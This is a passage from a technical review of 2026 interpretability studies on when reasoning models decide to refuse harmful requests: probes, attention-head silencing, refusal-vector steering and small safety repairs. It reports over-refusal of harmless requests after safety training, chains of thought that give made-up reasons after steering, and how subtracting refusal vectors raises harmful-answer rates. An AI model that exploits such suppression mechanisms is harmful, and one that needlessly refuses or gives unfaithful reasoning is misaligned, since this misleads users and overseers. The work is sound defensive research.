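The plateau is also an extrapolation, because the probe was trained only on the last closing token. An activation in the middle of a sentence about the law may not mean the same thing along $w$ as one at the start of an answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that directions from before the chain of thought and from within it generally had low cosine similarity, even though ablating either one reduced refusal.

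Training a probe only on harmful requests, comparing those the model refused with those it answered, would remove most of the topic difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues built their chain direction in roughly this way, and projecting Yin and colleagues' chains onto such a direction would be a good test. If the plateau survived for requests the model went on to answer, the suppression account would be much more convincing. Harmless questions with alarming wording, such as those in XSTest, would also be a useful test. If the model answers them without hesitation, a plateau there could hardly be an intention to refuse.

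Even a well-trained single probe might detect only part of the refusal signal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B answered more than half of a set of harmful requests only after at least three refusal directions were removed.

### Whether the closing tokens decide anything

The suppression account implies that the outcome changes at the end of the thinking. Yamaguchi and colleagues' results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B make that hard to believe, at least for contested requests, where the chain nearly always determined the outcome. Chains that lead to refusals end with the same closing tokens as chains that lead to harmful answers. If those tokens switch refusal off, they do so only after certain chains, so something in the chain must already have determined whether they will. In this model, the chain's opening sentence was often enough to determine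 the outcome.

Both studies fit the explanation that the outcome depends on the reasoning chain, but this probe can first detect it at the closing tokens. There, the model's next task changes from continuing the reasoning to starting the answer, so information about how to start the answer becomes relevant. The drop in the refusal signal would then mark where an earlier decision becomes detectable.

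*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* compared chains that ended in refusal with chains that ended in compliance. In two other models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-8B, the last-layer activations of the two groups were well separated at the first thinking token, less so in the middle, and well separated again at the end. This pattern is compatible with the cliff, since two groups that both score high during the thinking would be hard to tell apart until one group's score falls. The separation at the start is harder to reconcile with the suppression account. If a model's activations already differ before the first sentence according to whether it will comply, then the models that comply weren't all heading for refusal until the final tokens.

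The chain may also contain the reason for the change, an excuse like those that Yong and Bach found. In that case, the low refusal score at the end reflects the conclusion of the chain's argument, and nothing needs to have suppressed refusal. This can't account for every case, because many harmful answers followed chains without such an excuse. Sorting Yin and colleagues' chains by whether they contain one would show whether the cliff also occurs in chains that argue for refusal all the way through, where "suppression" would be the right word.

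### A drop at the other end of the chain

Nobody seems to have repeated the cliff measurement with the same kind of probe on the same models. The closest study is *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which compared three of DeepSeek's distilled models with chat models from the same families. It also found a sharp drop in a refusal signal, but at the first token of the thinking instead of the last.

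Their refusal vectors came from the chat models. They picked 200 of the attention heads that most influence whether the model begins its response with "I" or "Sure", and measured how each layer's activations changed when they removed these heads. On harmful prompts, the chat and reasoning models have similar projections onto these vectors while they process the request. At the first generated token, the chat model's projection stays high, but the reasoning model's drops sharply.

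The size of the collapse is the widening of the gap between the two models at that token, divided by the average size of the projections involved. It was 189% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 20% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 100% for the 14B Qwen version. The 7B model's collapse was about a ninth as large as the Llama model's, but its harmful-response rates were higher, at 59% on JailbreakBench and 49% on StrongREJECT, compared with 45% and 37% for the Llama model. If the collapse caused the harmful answers, the 7B model should have been the safer of the two.

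The comparison at this token is also rather uneven because a chat model's first token begins its answer, typically "I" in a refusal, while the reasoning model's begins its thinking and is nearly always "Okay" or "Alright". Yang, Yu and colleagues report that the reasoning model opens this way whether or not it eventually refuses. Since they selected the heads by their effect on the choice between "I" and "Sure", a model that opens with "Okay" could be expected to have a low projection for that reason alone. On harmless prompts, R1-Distill-Llama-8B's projection drops at the same point too, although the 7B Qwen model's stays fairly steady.

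The two studies find the drop in different places, but they don't contradict each other. Yin and colleagues' score starts rising early in the thinking, and it may well have dropped just before that. Across the two studies, a refusal signal can be high at the end of the prompt, low when the thinking starts, high in the middle of the thinking, and low again when the answer starts. Both drops occur where the model switches from one kind of text to another. This pattern would be strange for a stable intention, but it would be unsurprising for a vector that partly tracks what kind of token comes next.

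### Scoring and silencing attention heads

The closing tokens have no content of their own, so whatever lowers the score there presumably comes from earlier tokens through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore looked for the attention heads responsible.

Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream. Leaving aside the rescaling that models apply to activations, the log-odds at the last token are a sum of contributions:

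$$w\cdot h + b = \sum_k w\cdot o_k + \sum_l w\cdot m_l + w\cdot e + b$$

Here $o_k$ is the output of head $k$, $m_l$ is the output of the MLP in layer $l$, and $e$ is the token's initial activation. Yin and colleagues scored each head by applying the probe to its contribution alone. A score near 1 means the head pushes towards refusal, and a score near 0 means it pushes away from refusal. Most heads had little effect, but a small fraction, which they named refusal suppression heads, pushed strongly away from refusal.

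They silenced a head by multiplying its output by a factor $\gamma$ of zero (a factor above 1 would amplify it), then rescaled the result to keep its norm stable and the text coherent. They silenced 3% or 10% of the heads when measuring the probe score, but only 1% or 3% when the model wrote an answer, because silencing too many made the output collapse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B has 1,024 heads, so 3% is about 31 of them.

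Silencing 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score on JailbreakBench. Silencing 3% brought the harmful-response rate below 10%.

The first result was close to guaranteed, because silencing the heads that lower a score the most will raise the score unless later layers compensate. This would be true even if the probe had nothing to do with refusal. Suppose the log-odds at the last token are −1, which gives a score of 0.27, and one head contributes −2 to them. Without that head, the log-odds are +1 and the score is 0.73.

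The probe's average score at the last token more than doubled, so it must have started below 0.5. Yet in the data-selection test, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave harmful answers to only about a third of the JailbreakBench requests before any treatment. If the doubling applies to these models, either the average score understated how often they would refuse, or many of their harmless responses weren't refusals. Comparing the final score with the final answer for each request would show which explanation is right.

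The drop in harmful answers is much better evidence, because the experimenters didn't choose the heads based on the answers. It shows that these models can avoid harmful answers without new training and that a few dozen heads strongly influence whether they do, though it leaves several questions open.

- Silencing other heads might work too. Yin and colleagues don't report a comparison with the same number of random heads. This matters because a damaged model may give fewer harmful answers simply because it gives fewer useful ones. In Yan and colleagues' work on neurons, switching off random ones lowered the harmful-response rate by about two points.
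- The answers may be safer for a different reason than the cliff. The formula scales a head's output at every token, so if the heads stay silent while the model is thinking, it writes a different chain of thought. Yang, Meier and colleagues' steering worked far better when the model could also rewrite its chain, so the effect of the text can easily exceed the effect at the end. Silencing the heads only at the closing tokens, after an unchanged chain, would test the cliff itself.
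- Without refusal rates on harmless requests, it isn't clear whether the intervention restores a judgement about harm or makes the model decline more of everything.

The heads may also reduce refusal only as a side effect of their ordinary function. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Refusal built up gradually over the layers when the questions were open-ended, but when they were multiple choice, the choice of letter emerged abruptly in the middle layers. This happened in all three subjects, regardless of how often the models refused the open-ended version. In Llama, silencing the heads that drive the choice of letter restored part of the refusal, and here the researchers did check against random heads from the same layers. A head can therefore suppress refusal just by promoting another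 kind of response. Yin and colleagues' heads might similarly promote an answer that follows from the preceding thinking, which would reduce refusal because that thinking has usually been about how to do the task.

Yin and colleagues write that some readers may remain unconvinced by this kind of evidence, "and rightly so", since one activation can serve several purposes and models can compensate for a missing part. They also acknowledge that they examined mainly attention heads and not MLP layers. The scoring measures only what a head adds directly, so it would miss a head that lowers the refusal score by changing what later layers do.

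### Choosing training examples by the size of the fall

As a practical alternative to silencing heads, Yin and colleagues used the fall to choose data for safety training. If $I$ is the highest refusal score during the thinking and $I'$ is the score at the end, then each training prompt gets a misalignment score:

$$\mathrm{MS} = I - I'$$

They fine-tuned only on the prompts with the largest scores, a method they call Cliff-as-a-Judge. The prompts came from a pool of about 40,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful requests, some plain and some written to get past refusals. For comparison, they also trained on the full pool, on the examples that keyword matching flagged as unsafe, and on the examples that Llama Guard flagged.

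| | No safety training | Full pool | Keyword matching | Llama Guard | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0 | about 40,000 | 21,566 | 5,616 | 700 |
| JailbreakBench, harmful, Llama | 32.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful, Qwen | 31.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful, Llama | 19.0% | 2.0% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful, Qwen | 38.0% | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.8% | 6.0% |
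| MMLU-Pro, accuracy, Llama | 42.7% | 40.7% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
| MMLU-Pro, accuracy, Qwen | 45.4% | 42.9% | 43.4% | 43.7% | 44.7% |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy, Llama | 40.7% | 41.3% | 40.9% | 40.5% | 41.4% |
| ARC-Challenge, accuracy, Qwen | 41.8% | 39.9% | 40.8% | 40.4% | 41.2% |

The two models are R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The last four rows come from general tests of knowledge and reasoning. The 700 examples, about 1.7% of the pool, produce most of the full pool's effect.

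The trained models differ little on JailbreakBench. If the rates come from one answer to each of its 100 requests, a rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so 5.0% and 2.5% are hard to tell apart. The Qwen model does more clearly worse on WildJailbreak, with 6.0% harmful answers compared with 1.0% for the full pool. But WildJailbreak resembles the training data, so JailbreakBench is the better guide to how well the training generalises.

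Training on the 700 examples also lowered MMLU-Pro scores the least, but this may have little to do with how Yin and colleagues chose them. Fewer updates should change a model less and so do less damage. They trained for one pass with four examples per update, so the 700 examples gave 175 updates, compared with about 10,000 for the full pool.

The comparison doesn't include a random set of 700 examples, so it shows that a small set can be enough but gives little evidence about whether the cliff is a good way to choose one. Results with STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning that were selected without reference to a cliff, suggest that other small sets would also work. When Yang, Yu and colleagues trained the same two models on STAR-1, harmful responses on StrongREJECT fell from 37.3% to 0.3% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 0.2% in the Qwen model. However, refusals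 of harmless XSTest questions rose from 5.2% to 25.2% and from 13.2% to 41.6%, respectively. Yin and colleagues' comparison doesn't include over-refusal, so their 700 examples may have caused a similar increase.

The method also doesn't depend on the plateau being an intention to refuse. If the highest score during the thinking is close to 1 for almost every harmful prompt, then $I - I'$ is roughly $1 - I'$, and ranking by the fall is nearly the same as ranking by the final score. For example, two prompts with plateaus of 0.95 and 0.97 and final scores of 0.10 and 0.60 have falls of 0.85 and 0.37, and the final scores alone give the same order. Cliff-as-a-Judge may mostly find the harmful requests that a model is most certain to answer, which are sensible to train on whatever the reason the model answers them. Training on the 700 prompts with the lowest final scores would show whether using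 the plateau improves the selection.

### What there was to suppress

The suppression account holds only if the models have a refusal mechanism for the closing tokens to override. The two distilled models didn't inherit one from a chat model, so any they have must come from pretraining or from R1's text. It took only a few examples to repair them, which suggests that much of the mechanism was already in place, but small sets of examples can also teach a capable model new behaviors.

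The steering results in *First Token Matters* are more informative. Subtracting the chat model's refusal vectors from R1-Distill-Llama-8B's activations raised its harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 75%, and adding them lowered it to 21%. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, subtracting the vectors raised the rate from 59% to 87%, and adding them lowered it to 27%. Garbled output could account for some of the decrease, but random damage would be unlikely to produce more answers that a judge recognises as harmful.

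Each distilled model is more like a sibling or cousin of the chat model whose vectors controlled it than a descendant, so the shared mechanism probably draws on something in their pretrained models. But each model may instead have learned it separately from similar refusals. Du and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal direction had almost no effect in Meta's chat model, so if the base model supplies a shared component, a simple difference in means doesn't isolate it.

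Researchers could give the Llama-3.1-8B base model the harmful requests together with the distilled model's finished chains of thought, then apply Yin and colleagues' probe for the distilled model to each token. If the base model's score also rose to a plateau, distillation could not have created the plateau, which would probably reflect the content of the text. If the score then did not drop at the closing tokens, distillation would have added the distilled model's drop.

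## Predicting refusal from the first thinking token

A drop in the refusal signal at the end of the thinking may only reflect an outcome fixed earlier. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora used the activation at the first thinking token to predict fairly well whether four reasoning models would refuse. *First Token Matters* found that the refusal signal collapses at that same token, and that "Okay" is more likely than refusal words there even when the model goes on to refuse. Both results suggest that the written reasoning meaningfully affects the outcome in a minority of cases.

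### The probe and its two scores

The four models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues gave them 2,500 harmful requests. Of these, 2,000 were WildJailbreak prompts, written to get past refusals, and 500 came from FORTRESS, a test set on national security and public safety. They left out easier sets such as AdvBench, where the safer models refuse almost everything. They also used 6,750 harmless requests, many of which look dangerous. Each model answered each request once, and four safety classifiers voted on whether the final answer was a refusal. It counted as one if at least three said so, and a tie counted as compliance.

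The probe was a logistic regression on the top 100 principal components of the last layer's activation. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the requests and scoring the remaining fifth, so that each request's score came from a probe that wasn't trained on it.

They report AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off, and is the average of the share of refusals and the share of answers that the probe gets right. If two refused requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two answered ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. A cut-off of 0.5 gets one of the two refusals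 and one of the two answers right, so the balanced accuracy is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because Qwen3-8B answers 87% of the harmful requests, so a probe that always predicted an answer would be right 87% of the time.

At the first thinking token, AUROC ranged from 0.840 to 0.948 and balanced accuracy from 0.763 to 0.878. The abstract's "about 88%" is therefore the best balanced accuracy, and the worst is 76%. These ranges must describe harmful and harmless requests scored separately, because Qwen3-8B's AUROC on both together is 0.971, which is above the reported range. Scoring them separately makes this a better test than Yin and colleagues' probe, which could do well just by recognising harmful subject matter. That isn't enough to predict refusal when all the requests are harmful.

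### What the probe might be reading

The first word doesn't give the outcome away. A classifier that saw only that word had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.60 on the combined requests. The more demanding control would be a classifier that reads the request itself. Some requests are more blatant than others, and the activation at the first thinking token carries information about the whole prompt. If a plain text classifier could predict refusals nearly as well, the probe would mostly show that requests differ, and little about when the model settles on an outcome. (Recognising which test set a request came from can't explain the result. Olmo refuses 32% of the WildJailbreak requests and 11% of the FORTRESS ones, which by itself would give an AUROC of about 0.58.)

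Probes at 20 positions along the input predicted refusal poorly over most of the request and much better near its end. Most of the predictive information at the first thinking token therefore comes from the prompt. This information appears about as early as it could, since the model has only just read the full request.

The model's internal state at that point may not yet amount to a decision. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) examined verbalised readings of medical models' internal states. While the models were still processing the requests, the readings showed safety concerns for 11 of the 14 requests they went on to refuse, but refusal language for only 5. Once the models were writing, refusal language appeared for all 14. Six other requests raised the same concerns, but the models answered them. The sample is tiny, but the result is another example of models recognising harm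 before they refuse.

Ri and colleagues also measured how far apart the refused and answered groups lie at each point of the chain, with

$$J(t) = \frac{\lVert \mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

where $\mu_R$ and $\mu_C$ are the two groups' mean activations and the denominator is the spread within the groups. The high start, low middle and high end appear in all four models and in five others, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The low middle is hard to interpret. Halfway through, every chain is writing a different sentence, which widens the spread within each group, so $J$ would fall even if the gap between the means stayed the same. At the first token nearly every chain has the same word.

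### How often the outcome changes during thinking

To find out what the rest of the chain contributes, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains per request, cut each at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final answers from each cut. If a share $q$ of the eight answers are refusals, the cut scores $4q(1-q)$, which is 0 when all or none are refusals and 1 when they split evenly. The average score was below 0.2 at the 20% cut and fell further at later ones. The lowest possible score above 0 is 0.44, when one answer differs from the other seven, so at least half of the cuts must have produced either eight refusals or none.

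This measure doesn't quite support the paper's conclusion that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the thinking. A chain whose eight answers were all refusals at the 20% cut and all harmful at the end would score 0 both times. To detect such a change, the paper would need to compare $q$ between cuts. The measure also doesn't cover the first 20%, which can be many sentences in a long chain.

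Two further experiments compare outcomes. In the first, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking on and 32 with thinking off, then compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same for 70 to 97% of requests, depending on the model and on whether the requests were harmful. Where it changed, three models moved towards compliance on both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B moved towards refusal. Thinking did not make any of the models better at both refusing harmful requests and complying with harmless ones.

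The second experiment looked for switches between refusal and compliance in the text of the chains of thought. Three language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched sides at least once. The researchers then generated 100 answers from just before each switch and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of switches had no statistically detectable effect, and about three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

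These figures support the claim that much apparent deliberation has no effect on the outcome, but they also show that the reasoning sometimes matters. The four models made between 9 and 19 swings per 100 chains that shifted the outcome, and 87 to 98% of these shifted it in the direction of the text.

### Safety interventions and over-refusal

Ri and colleagues then tested nine published safety methods on each of the four models. Three of the methods insert text during thinking, and six train the model further. In 32 of the 36 combinations, the model refused more harmless requests than before, and no combination improved on both measures.

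| Model and method | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% |
| with ThinkSafe | 30.9% | 44.6% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% |
| with a safety reminder | 30.7% | 49.1% |
| with RAPO | 17.7% | 49.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% |
| with STAR-1 | 71.7% | 14.8% |

ThinkSafe fine-tunes a model on safe reasoning that the model itself wrote. RAPO rewards a model for matching the amount of safety reasoning to the risk. The reminder is the sentence "Let's think about safety first", placed at the start of the thinking.

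The researchers describe most of this as movement along a trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals. That is too harsh for some combinations. If the log-odds of refusal for harmful and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold until Olmo refused 82% of the harmful requests, as it does with RAPO, would have made it refuse about 75% of the harmless ones. It actually refused 50%, so RAPO also improved the separation between the two, although its training data included WildJailbreak prompts, which may have made the test easier. STAR-1 on GPT-OSS does fit the researchers' description, since the model just became more willing to answer both kinds of request.

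The probe on the first thinking token predicts the outcome that will follow if nobody interferes. That outcome can still change, since adding a five-word reminder at the start of Olmo's thinking lowered the share of harmful answers by 40 percentage points.

### Refusal words at the onset of thinking

Yang, Yu and colleagues call the drop that they found at the first generated token "onset refusal collapse". To find its source, they used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model not to use a word can backfire, gives the formula:

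$$P^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{(l)})\big)$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the activation after layer $l$, and $W_U$ holds the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. The formula gives the next-token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at layer $l$, which at the last layer are its real probabilities. Ranking the tokens at every layer shows which ones rise or fall from one layer to the next.

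The researchers split the distilled models' responses to harmful requests into those that ended in refusal and those that ended in harmful instructions. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the ranking in the deep layers, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. In an example from the last layer of a 32-layer model, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55, "Alright" 0.45, and "I" almost zero.

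Yang, Yu and colleagues conclude that the habit of opening with "Okay" overrides the safety signal until the reasoning has begun. But a word can drop in rank while the signal supporting it stays the same. Suppose the output vectors of "Okay" and "Sorry" are (2, 0) and (0, 2), and an activation at layer 20 is (1, 2). Ignoring normalisation, "Okay" scores 2 and "Sorry" scores 4. If later layers add (4, 0), the activation becomes (5, 2) and the scores become 10 and 4. "Sorry" drops to second place, although the activation's second component, which supports it, is still 2.

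The loss of rank probably doesn't explain the harmful answers, since it also happens before refusals. It mainly shows that a reasoning model has learned to start thinking before it answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), which used the same method to follow "sorry" through 17 refusals, warns that the method shows when a word becomes the leading prediction but doesn't identify where refusal is decided.

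This also explains how the first token can look like a collapse in one study and a good predictor in the other. The top-ranked word depends on a few directions in the activation, and it is "Okay" whether or not the model later refuses. A probe can use any of the thousands of other directions to predict refusal.

Yang, Yu and colleagues then asked which words of the prompt produce the "Okay". In the reasoning models, instruction words such as "Write" outweighed harmful words by about 3.3 to 1 in responses that ended in refusal and 3.5 to 1 in harmful ones. In the chat models, the ratio was about 2 to 1. The comparison is uneven because the researchers traced the preference for "Okay" over "Sorry" in the reasoning models but for "Sorry" over "Okay" in the chat models, and harmful words can be expected to matter more for "Sorry".

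### Intervening at the first token

Interventions at the first thinking token are better evidence that it matters. Forcing the thinking to begin with the word "Safety" reduced harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 49.2% to 20.1% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Longer phrases, up to eight tokens, did no better overall. Adding the chat models' refusal vectors only at the first generated token lowered the rates to 7.4% and 15.0%.

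So a brief change at the start can alter the outcome many tokens later. It may work through the text, as the opening sentences did in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments, because a chain that starts with "Safety" will probably go on to discuss safety. A neutral but unusual first word would be a useful control, since part of the effect might come from replacing the usual "Okay".

As a remedy, Yang, Yu and colleagues propose SafeToken, an artificial token placed at the end of the prompt, just before the thinking. They froze the model and trained only the token's embedding, the list of numbers the first layer receives for it. For the Llama model, they trained 4,096 numbers on 1,000 safety examples.

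| Before → after SafeToken | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, harmful | 37.3% → 2.2% | 49.2% → 4.8% | 5.8% → 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 50.8% → 23.2% | 52.7% → 24.9% | 39.8% → 16.4% |
| XSTest, harmless refused | 5.2% → 11.6% | 13.2% → 37.2% | 1.6% → 11.2% |
| MATH500, accuracy | 75.2% → 75.2% | 78.4% → 82.0% | 79.6% → 82.8% |
| GPQA, accuracy | 46.0% → 42.9% | 52.0% → 51.0% | 53.5% → 46.0% |

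The effect on plain harmful requests is large for so few trained parameters, but it is about half as large on WildJailbreak's disguised requests. The researchers suggest that disguised prompts keep the model from recognising harm, so a repair at the start of thinking comes too late. Over-refusal rose in all three models, as Ri and colleagues would predict, though the increase in the Llama model was much smaller than after full fine-tuning on STAR-1.

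The token's position matters a great deal. The same kind of token trained for the start of the prompt gave harmful-response rates of 41.9% and 64.9%, worse than with no token at all. With SafeToken in place, the refusal projection in the Llama model no longer drops at the onset. This is consistent with the drop causing harmful answers, but SafeToken was also trained to trigger safety reasoning, which could reduce harmful answers and raise the projection independently.

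### Three proposed times of decision

Whether a model refuses might be determined before its thinking begins, in the opening sentences of the thinking, or at the end of it. These three proposals are based on different prompts and types of experiment.

| Proposed time | Study | Requests | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before thinking | Ri and colleagues | Broad sets, harmful and harmless | Prediction from activations |
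| Opening sentences | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Selected for varying outcomes | Resampling from fixed text |
| End of thinking | Yin and colleagues | Harmful | Prediction, and silencing attention heads |

A hypothetical model receives 100 requests. It refuses 38 and answers another 38 regardless of what it writes in its chain of thought. For each of the other 24, it is equally likely to begin its chain with either of two sentences, one of which always leads to refusal and the other always to an answer. On average, the model refuses 50 requests and answers 50.

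A perfect probe applied before the first sentence classifies all 76 settled requests correctly. It can only guess on the 24 contested ones, and gets 12 right. Its accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 88%. If it gives every contested request the same intermediate score, its AUROC is 0.97. Yet the text alone determines the outcome in every contested case, and swapping the first sentence would reverse it.

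Ri and colleagues would test all 100 requests and find that they can mostly predict the outcome in advance. Yamaguchi and colleagues would study only the 24, since they drew their 32 requests per model from those whose scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.43 over all answers and at most 0.03 within a chain. If a request has five chains, each leading only to refusals or only to full answers, the first condition requires two chains to lead to one outcome and three to the other. A probe that sees only the prompt must make the same prediction for all five, so it can't be right more than three times. The selection therefore guarantees that early prediction will do badly and that the chain will matter, but the finding that the first sentence matters most doesn't follow from how the requests were selected.

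The invented proportions are plausible. The spread in scores that Yamaguchi and colleagues measured would correspond to 21 evenly split requests in 100 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 9 for GPT-OSS-20B. When a reasoning model decides whether to refuse may therefore depend on the request as well as the model.

Prompt selection doesn't explain everything, because prediction and intervention also measure different things. The chain could determine the outcome even for the 76 settled requests. A model that reasons through each request in writing and reaches the same verdict every time is as predictable as one that doesn't need the chain. The last layer's activation at a token is used only to choose the next token, while later tokens attend to activations from earlier layers. Because Ri and colleagues' probe reads the last layer, it detects a by-product of whatever carries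 the outcome forward, even when its prediction is right.

Experiments on tool use show the same gap between predicting a decision and changing it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used activations from before the reasoning to predict, with very high confidence, whether a model would call an external tool. Steering along the direction used for prediction reversed 7 to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the test. When a decision was reversed, the chain of thought often contained made-up reasons for the new choice. For refusal, Yang, Meier and colleagues found that steering R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed only a minority of refusals while the original chain of thought stayed in place.

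Early prediction can also fail, which makes its success with refusal more informative. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that reasons about whether to intervene. A probe applied before the reasoning had an AUROC of 0.664, barely above the 0.631 of a text-only classifier, and its predictions improved sharply at the end of the chain. With thinking off, a probe at the same position reached 0.997. Refusal in Ri and colleagues' models looks much more like the thinking-off case, though not entirely.

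The end of the thinking is the least likely point at which refusal is usually decided, because the outcome is often predictable long before then. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the thinking short made the final drop smaller and refusals more common. This shows that thinking can weaken a refusal, but it suggests that the effect comes from the text as a whole rather than the closing tokens.

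### Where in training the early signal comes from

Ri and colleagues leave open whether the early signal originates in pretraining, instruction tuning or later training, but two of their comparisons offer hints. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, which adds RLVR to Phi-4-Reasoning, has the same pattern as its parent, with high AUROC at the start of the chain and low AUROC in the middle, so this reinforcement learning didn't noticeably make the outcome depend more on the chain. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces from other models lowered the first-token AUROC by about 0.11 on average.

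Researchers could run the missing control on a base model by giving Llama-3.1-8B the same requests, followed by "Okay", and training a probe on its activations to predict which requests R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses. If this probe predicted refusals as well as one trained on the distilled model's activations, the early signal would be a property of the request that the base model already represents, and distillation would only have determined what the model does with it.

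## Restoring refusal in reasoning models with small interventions

Training a single token nearly ended harmful answers to plain requests in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and training on 700 examples had a similar effect in Cliff-as-a-Judge. Such small repairs suggest that reasoning models still have a working refusal mechanism and that something suppresses it. Four studies from 2026 make or assume some version of this argument. Most of their repairs work with little loss of mathematical ability. But none of the four studies tested its repair on a model that had never learned to refuse, so the ease of these repairs is only weak evidence of suppression.

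### Pruning the weights used for reasoning

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning training masks a model's safety mechanism. They first tried three ways of adding safety text to the prompt. The most effective, demonstrations of safe behaviour, lowered the harmful-response rate on JailbreakBench from 33% to 17% in R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 45% to 23% in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 11 points in both models.

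They conclude that training did not remove the safety mechanism. But a prompt can produce refusals in a model that has had no safety training, as the Vicuna system prompt did in Pythia.

The loss in mathematics suggested to them that reasoning and safety compete, so they removed weights that matter for reasoning and measured harmful answers again. They scored each weight by its size and by how strongly its input is active on a given dataset:

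$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

A weight of 0.5 whose input has norm 10 scores 5, while a weight of 2 whose input has norm 1 scores 2. They took the 40% of weights that scored highest on a set of reasoning examples and deleted those that weren't also in the top 30% on a safety dataset. Harmful answers became clearly less common in both models. Deleting a random 20% of the weights made little difference.

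The deletion result is better evidence than the prompts, because deleting weights can hardly teach a model anything new. But the choice of weights to delete can still shape behaviour, and the targeted deletion protected the weights most active on safety data, while the random deletion did not. A fairer control would delete the weights for an unrelated skill and spare the same safety weights. The two deletions may also have removed different amounts, since the procedure can remove anywhere from 10% to 40% of the weights.

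The pruned models may also have given fewer harmful answers because they gave fewer useful ones. Li and colleagues don't report how often these models refused or how well they could still do mathematics. If pruning stopped the models from writing a proper chain of thought, the result might only repeat what Latif and colleagues found in Qwen3, where switching thinking off made unsafe answers rarer. That would be equally consistent with the decision to refuse having moved into the chain of thought and with the refusal mechanism being masked.

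### Training the full model to match the pruned one

A pruned model is no use for reasoning, so Li and colleagues used it only as a target. Their method, SafeReAct, works as follows:

1. Give the pruned model harmful prompts from HarmBench, each followed by a reminder not to generate harmful or misleading content, and record its activations at every fifth layer.
2. Give the full model the same prompts without the reminder, and train it to reduce the distance between its activations and the recorded ones. This distance is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$.
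3. Also give it about 1,000 reasoning examples, and penalise any change in its activations on them. This penalty is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$.

The two losses share the training according to the current step $t$ out of a total of $T$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

Only safety counts at the start of training, and by the end the two have equal weight. Training needs no example answers, takes 300 steps on one GPU, and changes only small adapters, which are low-rank matrices added to the model's weights.

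Li and colleagues compared SafeReAct with two earlier methods. Circuit breakers train a model to shift its activations on harmful content away from their original values, in order to disrupt harmful output. SafeChain fine-tunes a model on about 50,000 examples with safe reasoning written by R1.

| | No repair | Circuit breakers | SafeChain | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-Llama-8B** | | | | |
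| JailbreakBench, harmful | 33% | 2% | 27% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful | 29% | 5% | 8% | 1% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 88% | 85% | 63% | 87% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 81% | 79% | 66% | 80% |
| **R1-Distill-Qwen-7B** | | | | |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 45% | 47% | 8% | 1% |
| AdvBench, harmful | 29% | 40% | 5% | 0% |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 92% | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 83% | 82% | 70% | 81% |
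| **R1-Distill-Qwen-14B** | | | | |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 23% | 17% | 7% | 0% |
| AdvBench, harmful | 21% | 20% | 7% | 1% |
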